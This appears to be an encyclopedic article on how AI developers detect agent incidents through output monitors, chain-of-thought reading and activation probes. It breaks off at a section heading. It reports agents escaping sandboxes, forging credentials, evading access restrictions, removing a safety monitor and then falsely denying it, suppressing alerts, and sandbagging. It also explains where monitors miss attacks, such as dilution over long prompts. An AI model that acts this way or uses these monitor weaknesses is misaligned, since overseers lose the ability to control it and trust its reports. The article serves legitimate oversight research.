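# Internal model signals and observed outputs as triggers for AI incidents

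## Internal signals, observed outputs and incident triggers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so some of the text it produces runs as commands on a computer. The companies that build and operate agents monitor them for problems such as deception, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. They can examine the network's outputs, which include its answers, written reasoning, commands and the changes those commands make. They can also take measurements inside the network while it computes. Either kind of evidence can be used in an incident trigger, a preset condition that starts a response such as a review by a person or the suspension of a training run.

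Developers now measure models' internal signals in daily operation as well as in research. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. OpenAI published the post in August 2026, a month after agents in one of its security evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

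### From prompt to effect

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program fails its tests and fix it. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no internet access. The fix requires a software package that the sandbox lacks, and the agent downloads it from an outside server.

The task begins as a text prompt, which software splits into tokens (words or parts of words). A filter can already check the request at this stage, before any harm has happened, but this request is harmless and contains no sign of what follows.

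The tokens then pass through the network's layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations to recognise some property, can score these numbers before the model starts its reply. Any intervention at this point must be automatic because the next token follows within a fraction of a second. Software that acts on the score can still stop the reply before it contains a command.

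The network uses the last layer's activation to compute a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, with the probability of token *i* equal to exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The distribution may put 0.97 on one token or be spread over dozens, and this spread is one measure of internal uncertainty, meaning the model's uncertainty about the next token. Internal signals come from either the activations or these probabilities. Sampling software draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the network repeats the calculation on the longer text.

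After some hundreds of such rounds, the agent has written that the package is missing, the sandbox blocks downloads and another route may exist. A text monitor, a classifier or second language model that scores transcripts for trouble, can read this reasoning. How much time remains before the agent acts depends on when the monitor runs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's reviewing model reads its most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent may issue many commands within one turn, so a monitor on that schedule can read the plan after the agent has carried it out.

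The tool call is also text, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. A separate program reads the call and executes it. That program is the last chance to prevent the action, because it can hold the call until a check has finished or a person has approved it.

Once the command runs and the outside server answers, network logs record the connection. It is then too late to prevent the connection, but serious damage often comes several steps later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its newer monitors. In the replay, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same work, notes that OpenAI produced the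 reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared. Business Today also describes a live case from September, in which a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

An internal signal therefore comes seconds or perhaps minutes before the tool call, and only an automatic response can use that lead. People respond over hours, as long as the gap between a first escape and the eventual damage, so an alert from reasoning or network logs may be early enough for them.

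### Why the chain of thought counts as output

Authors disagree about whether chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is an internal signal or an observed output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's monitors as tracking "internal model reasoning". OpenAI's August post introduces its activation classifiers under a heading about chain-of-thought monitoring, which puts two different kinds of evidence under one name.

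The chain of thought counts as an output because the model generates it token by token, as it does an answer, and a monitor can read it without access to activations. It remains an output when operators hide it from users, as they often do. Like any statement, it can mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's motives accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives.

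Whether a model's reasoning counts as an internal signal or an output can affect whether a company pauses a run. If a company's rule requires both an internal signal and an observed output before anyone pauses a run, a high probe score and a suspicious line of reasoning satisfy the rule only if reasoning counts as output.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that is harder to classify as an internal signal or an output. Software appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude replies with a brief safety assessment of the conversation that names the kind of harm, if any, and gives a priority score for human review. The method needs little extra computation because it reuses the stored internal computations from the conversation. Self-assessment is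 still an output, however, because the monitor receives a statement by the model.

### Alerts, triggers, incidents and hazards

An alert is a notice that a score has crossed its threshold, and a trigger ties that condition to a consequence. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Microsoft in which a monitor marks a service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity ticket if more than 4% of its calls fail over 60 minutes. Engineers set the quantity, threshold, time window and consequence in advance.

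Cloud engineers call such a ticket an incident, even when it turns out to be a false alarm. In AI safety, an incident is an event in the world that caused harm or breached a safeguard, and a hazard is an event that plausibly could. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that published definitions draw this line in different places. Several policy definitions require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that no widely adopted system collects near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect theirs.

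The coding agent's download is an incident under the broader definition even if the package was harmless, because the agent breached its sandbox. If the agent had found the open route and left it alone, the route would still have been a hazard. A probe score of 0.97 is evidence of a possible incident or hazard, and the alert it triggers may be a false alarm.

### The ladder of responses

Responses to an alert differ greatly in how much time and disruption they involve. The least demanding is to log it, keeping the score and the transcript for later. A review takes computing time if another model does the reading, and working time if a person does. Paging calls someone on duty away from other work, possibly at night. A pause stops the agent or the training run and delays everything that depends on it. The most demanding response is to notify an authority, for which the legal deadlines that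 Sidhu and colleagues list range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm.

OpenAI's August procedure includes most of these steps. Activation classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false. The classifiers only trigger an investigation, and the system pages staff based on what the investigators find.

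Escalation can also fail after an alert has been raised. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own technical report, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach in July. It is not clear that a more sensitive detector would have helped, since OpenAI already had an alert and did not respond to it adequately.

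### Measuring a monitor

Research on monitors repeatedly uses four measures. The invented counts below are for a monitor that scored 10,000 agent tasks, 100 of which were actually bad.

| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. A reviewer who opens every flagged case would find more harmless ones than bad ones, despite the low false positive rate, because harmless cases are so much more common.

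AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. The monitor scored the 80 flagged bad tasks above the 9,801 unflagged harmless ones, so it ranked at least 80 × 9,801 pairs correctly. It scored the 20 missed bad tasks below the 99 false alarms, so it ranked at least 20 × 99 pairs wrongly. The counts don't show the order of the other pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.998. Even a good AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a threshold the operator can use in practice.

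The meaning of published figures depends on the denominator and on who or what decided which cases were bad. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. A stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, so the figures measure agreement with that classifier and omit harmful conversations that both systems missed. Chen and colleagues give a "false alarm rate" of 11.0% for generative-AI services, but this is the share of monitor-raised incidents that were false alarms, which corresponds to a precision of 89%. It gives little indication of how often the monitors react to normal operation.

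### How incidents come to light today

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5.0%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings brought the other 456 to light.

"Internal" in that study means inside the organisation that deployed the system. An employee noticing a problem while reading chat logs would therefore count as internal monitoring, even though the employee sees only outputs. The 24 cases therefore provide no evidence about activations or any other internal model signal.

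Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably under-represents incidents that a company detects and resolves before the public hears of them, so the 5.0% figure is not the success rate of company monitoring. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news reports capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour acute, dramatic events reported in English. In the 480-incident study, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act, against 5.3% of the rest. Part of that gap comes from how the study measured compliance, because its coding scheme used the method of detection as one indicator.

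In Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, by contrast, humans reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest. Humans reported 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Both figures come from an analysis by Chen and colleagues, and Sidhu and colleagues cite the first. The humans include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. To explain the higher share, Chen and colleagues point to the immaturity of the generative-AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview, and to monitors adapted from other kinds of cloud service. Users were often the ones to notice invalid answers from a model.

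Most of these incidents were ordinary breakdowns. Among the severe cases, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid model output. The automated monitors tracked processor load, response time, failed calls and similar measures. A monitor that detects outages well may fail to detect an agent that leaves its sandbox while every service runs normally.

Neither dataset shows how many incidents a reading of activations would have caught. The Hugging Face case does not settle the matter either. Diario TI reports that it began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, and the later replay tested several layers of monitoring together. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an older objection to research on model internals, which is that being able to interpret something inside a model does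 not establish a safety benefit over simpler checks on behaviour. The objection is weaker when an internal signal triggers only a log entry, which takes almost no resources, than when it triggers a pause or a report to a regulator. It remains unclear which of these responses an internal signal should be allowed to trigger, and with what corroboration.

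## How monitors that read outputs raise an alarm

Output monitors use text and records that a person could also read. Some check a single message, some review hours of an agent's work, and some watch network traffic. Users who notice a problem and complain also count as output monitors.

### Filters on prompts and answers

A filter reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and can reject the prompt or hold back the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. It sends whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. This saves computation because the slower model reads only what the classifier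 has flagged. Some of the first-stage classifiers now work from activations, so that stage is no longer purely an output monitor.

A topic filter misses problems that arise from a harmless request, such as the coding agent's download, which may not appear in the agent's final answer. Filters also work poorly on tasks that are legitimate or dangerous depending on who does them. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive security work, and it gives vetted researchers more permissive settings.

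### Language models that read transcripts

A text monitor needs the trajectory (the full sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results) to catch an agent that misbehaves on a harmless task. OpenAI tests three versions of this monitor. A chain-of-thought-only monitor reads the inputs and the written reasoning. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in production, reads all of these.

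The length of the record a monitor reads matters because each step of a violation can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one failure, IT Brief UK reports, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was taking steps to bypass a scanner. OpenAI then added monitoring that tracks the direction of a whole session and can pause it.

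The monitor for Astra's outside users runs alongside the agent without holding each command until a check finishes. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Another model has to read every trajectory, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to a "significant compute cost" for covering all external use of Astra with tools. Coverage also varies by interface. Some requests from software developers carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert about one request but cannot join several into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

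### OpenAI's coding-agent monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full conversation, including the chain of thought and tool calls. It assigned each interaction a category and a severity in a review within 30 minutes of completion, so it could start an investigation but not prevent an action. OpenAI hoped that faster reviews would eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

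Over five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. That averages six or seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories.

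The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that they had not. This is encouraging, but the comparison cannot reveal cases that both the employees and the monitor missed. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate, the share of truly bad cases that the monitor misses, on open-ended real traffic.

Having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find what a monitor missed when bad cases are rare. If one unflagged trajectory in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find one example, yet 20 million trajectories would contain about 200. Reviewers would also have to recognise misbehaviour that the monitor had missed. Testers can measure a monitor's recall by planting cases, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they think to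 plant. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though the company noted that the test was in several respects easier than real deployment. The monitor also did not cover some traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. OpenAI put this at less than 0.1%, which could still amount to thousands of trajectories.

In one case that triggered an alert, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked wrong, then eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. Investigators used the alert's record to trace the behaviour to the wording of the developer's instructions. After OpenAI changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

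### Logs and user reports

System and network logs record connections, logins and changes to files. A rule can raise an alarm as soon as a matching entry arrives, and simple rules need no language model. But logs show little of an agent's purpose, and an agent with valid credentials can look like an authorised user. CyberScoop reports that, before the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's agents exchanged a forged administrator token for a properly signed one. By 4 July the agents had a permanent account and scripts that ran commands as the service they had compromised. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the credentials only after the service failed that day, a week after the alert of 27 June.

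User reports usually come last, after someone has noticed a wrong answer or a missing file. Collecting them takes the developer little effort, but each one still needs an investigation. Users rely on what the interface shows them and often on the agent's own account of its work, which can be false. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code and later incorrectly denied doing so.

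### Checking an alert against the record

The main advantage of an output alert is that a reviewer can compare it with what happened. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and simulated tool responses, and its monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A reviewer can find the command in the transcript and check that the user's request did not explicitly permit taking the token. Reviewers may still disagree about what the request implied, but they can all consult the same text.

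A monitor that reads outputs can observe harms such as a deleted database or a leaked password, whatever the network's activations were at the time. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that for many severe kinds of misalignment, highly destructive actions are incriminating enough to be flagged by a monitor that sees only actions.

The record these monitors read is reliable only while agents cannot change it. Axios reported that during the July attack, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Separately, on 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent suppressed automatic security alerts after deciding that an instruction not to send Slack messages also covered them. A probe that sent its alerts through the same software would be exposed to the same interference.

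### Why the chain of thought helps

A model's actions sometimes don't show its intent. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, it may lack the capability or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, but the written reasoning may contain the decision to fail. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models planning to cheat on coding tasks often said so outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model can spot that sentence more easily than a person can find the same trick in 10,000 lines of code.

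OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a model's chain of thought with monitors that see only its actions and final outputs, across 24 test environments. The monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting. In some environments, the researchers added a hint to a question and tested whether a monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the answer. In others, they asked the monitor to identify the steps a model had taken or to predict a property such as cheating. They scored monitors by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases left unflagged. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and one that flags everything scores zero.

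Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform nearly as well as a larger one while revealing more, but it needed extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, mostly because of what it wrote in its new chain of thought and less because of its answers. Developers could ask this only about transcripts that already look suspicious.

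*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as an imperfect method. A model does part of its computation without writing anything down, and training can change what it writes. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in its 2025 experiments, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

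### Why it may help less in future

In March 2026 the evidence was still reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that when its chain of thought was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the chain's form, such as avoiding a certain word, only 0.3% of the time. More reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models worse at this. A model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

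GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend six months later. Its control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, using results from OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
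| Instructions about the chain of thought obeyed, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the chain of thought obeyed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems solved without written reasoning, at 50% reliability (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Recall of a chain-of-thought-only monitor when the model sandbags and has orders to evade detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

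AISI cautions that the maths result may be inflated if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

Even when nobody encouraged evasion, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. Monitoring based only on actions improved, though not always for good reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods.

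OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. A chain-of-thought-only monitor caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present. Its recall then fell substantially, although the researchers had not asked Astra to hide anything, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A full-context monitor still caught every successful attack because the attacks were visible in the commands.

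Adding the model's actions to what a monitor reads does not help it detect sandbagging, because those actions look innocent. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor had close to zero recall for both models, even with the full trajectory. On a software benchmark, its recall was 2.1% when Astra was instructed to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, but in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

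OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve difficult maths problems secretly during a coding task, a full-context monitor always noticed. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Monitoring was imperfect for two small models even on questions where they gave a hinted answer only after reasoning in writing. A model that needs to reason in writing may therefore still not write what a monitor is looking for.

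In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes. Developers have to supervise models' tool use and messages to others but try to leave reasoning unsupervised, which is harder as models increasingly mix the three. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning out.

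A model's architecture could also make its reasoning harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines small models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding words. When the researchers pushed the models to conceal their reasoning, more loops made that reasoning harder to monitor on some logic, science and engineering tasks, while results on five other tasks stayed fairly stable. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but is still investigating the cause.

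OpenAI says activation monitoring is one of the alternatives it is studying. Pachocki sees great value in combining it with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. The company admits it is uncertain whether this work will preserve its confidence in monitoring as models improve. Business Today reports that by October, activation probes were the first layer of OpenAI's expanded monitoring system.

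## How a probe turns activations into an alarm score

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed account of their activation probes in January 2026. Their designs differ, but both build on the same short calculation.

### Learning the weights

To train a probe that detects, for example, requests for help with cyberattacks, developers collect attack requests, labelled 1, and harmless requests, labelled 0. They run each request through the model they want to monitor and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the network. Training the probe does not change the model.

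Activations in large models contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the training set has one harmful example with the activation (2, 0, 1) and one harmless example with the activation (0, 2, 1), each a single token long. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, together with a constant *b* called the bias. Its score for an activation *x* is

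*s* = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*

The sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), converts the score into a value between 0 and 1, which the training software compares with the label.

If the weights and bias start at zero, both examples score 0 and the sigmoid gives 0.5 for each. The error is the label minus this value, so it is +0.5 for the harmful example and −0.5 for the harmless one. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, multiplies each example's activations by its error and adds the results to the weights. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.5 × (2, 0, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, −1, 0). The bias stays at zero because the two errors cancel. After this step, the harmful example scores 2 and the harmless one −2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88 and 0.12.

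The third weight is still zero because the third number was the same in both examples. The training rule uses any difference between the harmful and harmless examples, so if the third number had been 1 in the harmful one and 0 in the harmless one, its weight would now be 0.5, even if that number had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

Real training repeats these steps over many more examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report training Google DeepMind's probes for 1,000 steps on 3,175 prompts. Most of their designs also pass each activation through a small neural network before applying the weights, so the probe can respond to combinations of numbers.

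### From token scores to one score

The probe scores each token in a prompt, and developers need a pooling rule to turn these scores into one for the whole text. They can use the last token's score alone, since its activation carries information from the tokens before it. But that information is compressed and filtered, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), and pooling over all the tokens recovers some of what is lost.

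The simplest rule that uses every token is the mean. For a text of *n* tokens, the pooled score is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b*

Because each token has its own score, developers can also display the scores as a heatmap over the text, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The heatmap shows a reviewer which passage raised the average.

Averaging works badly when the harmful passage is short and the text is long. In an eight-token prompt, two adjacent tokens in the middle might form a harmful passage and score 3 each, while the other six score −2. The mean is then −0.75. If the same passage sits in the middle of a 1,000-token text whose other tokens also score −2, the mean is −1.99, compared with −2 without the passage. The maximum is 3 in both texts, but it would also be 3 for a harmless text in which a single token scored 3 by accident.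 The table compares five rules on these invented texts, with an alarm for any pooled score above 1.

| Pooling rule | Passage in 8 tokens | Passage in 1,000 tokens | One stray token in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | −1.99 | −1.38 |
| Maximum | 3.00, alarm | 3.00, alarm | 3.00, alarm |
| Highest moving average | 1.81, alarm | 1.75, alarm | 0.63 |
| Highest two-token average | 3.00, alarm | 3.00, alarm | 0.50 |
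| Attention | 1.56, alarm | −1.93 | 0.57 |

Each new value of the exponential moving average is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. The pooled score is the highest value the average reaches. A single high-scoring token barely lifts the average above zero, but two in a row push it over the threshold. Kramár and colleagues credit this rule to earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025).

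The two-token average is a small version of the "max of rolling means" rule, which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The rule averages the scores in a short window as the window slides along the text, and keeps the highest average.

In attention pooling, the probe learns a further vector *q*, the query, which determines how much each token counts:

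*S* = Σⱼ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ) *s*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ)

The table assumes that *q*·*x* is 2 for the high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest, so each high-scoring token gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times the weight of an ordinary one. In a text of eight tokens, this gives the two high-scoring tokens most of the weight. But in a text of 1,000, the other 998 tokens together far outweigh them, and the passage has little effect on the score, much as in a plain average.

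Rules based on a maximum have the opposite weakness, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

The last step is to compare the pooled score with the threshold, which developers set according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. All of these rules can produce a score before the text ends. Kramár and colleagues show that even an attention probe can update its score at each token by keeping a running average and the total of the weights so far.

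### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work, and both resemble ordinary programming. The probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the network and score only the input, so they could not have detected the coding agent's unauthorised download.

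The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and a small number of conversations with several turns, then tested them on nine sets of prompts that differed from the training data. The four harmless sets contained ordinary short requests, security questions that look like attacks, conversations that discuss security without turning malicious, and coding requests padded with code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The other five contained short attacks, attacks placed inside long code, conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. The researchers excluded long attacks built on requests from the training data, which left 436 of the 2,147 long attacks.

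They combined the error rates into one weighted figure. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, chose the threshold that minimised this figure on separate validation data, and kept the best version. The table gives some of the test results.

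| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
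| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Attention pooling missed 88% of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. An operator who tested either probe only on short prompts would not have discovered this.

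The researchers' MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each. It missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. The rolling attention probe kept both missed attacks and false alarms low on long prompts, even though it wasn't trained on any. It calculates attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests because it outperformed the linear, attention and MultiMax probes by a statistically significant margin. A variant had a slightly lower combined error but far wider margins of error. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

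Pooling affected the combined error far more than the random starting point of training did. The gap between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was more than ten times the difference between starting points. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at one based on maxima. On academic datasets where the test prompts resembled the training prompts, ordinary attention pooling was among the best designs, so the case for maxima depends on prompt length changing between training and testing.

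The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, because it uses activations the monitored model has already calculated, whereas a separate language model has to process the whole prompt again. Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes both as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and as better than it. In their main results, the selected probe had a combined error of 2.6% and Flash had 2.0%, with wide margins of error, which supports "comparable" but not "better".

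The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. When the researchers gave misses a fifth of their original weight, the selected probe had a lower error than Flash (0.9% against 1.3%). Under that weighting, the ordinary attention probe also matched the 0.9% error of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, even though the probe missed 92% of long attacks.

### Consulting a language model only on unclear cases

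A probe and a language model can be combined in a cascade, a staged arrangement like OpenAI's filter for prompts and answers. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold and as misuse if it is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies prompts that score between the two.

To find good thresholds, the researchers start with the language model deciding every case, then reassign the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cases to the probe, beginning with those that add the least error. Some of these changes reduce the error because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. In the main result, the combined system sent 8% of cases to Flash and made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting. Sending Flash more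 cases than the best-performing share made the results worse. The researchers warn that most of the settings they compared have overlapping margins of error.

The probe's score alone determines how a prompt is classified when it falls below the lower threshold or above the upper one. An attack that scores very low therefore never reaches the language model, and a prompt that scores very high is classified as misuse without the language model reviewing it.

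The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor the cascade significantly reduces the success of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts a request in response to the defence. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten, while Flash missed 21%. The researchers counted a rewritten attack as successful only if Gemini's answer was still harmful, so the misses are not just requests that had become harmless.

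Drawing on this work, Google has nevertheless deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so rates on live traffic may differ.

### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

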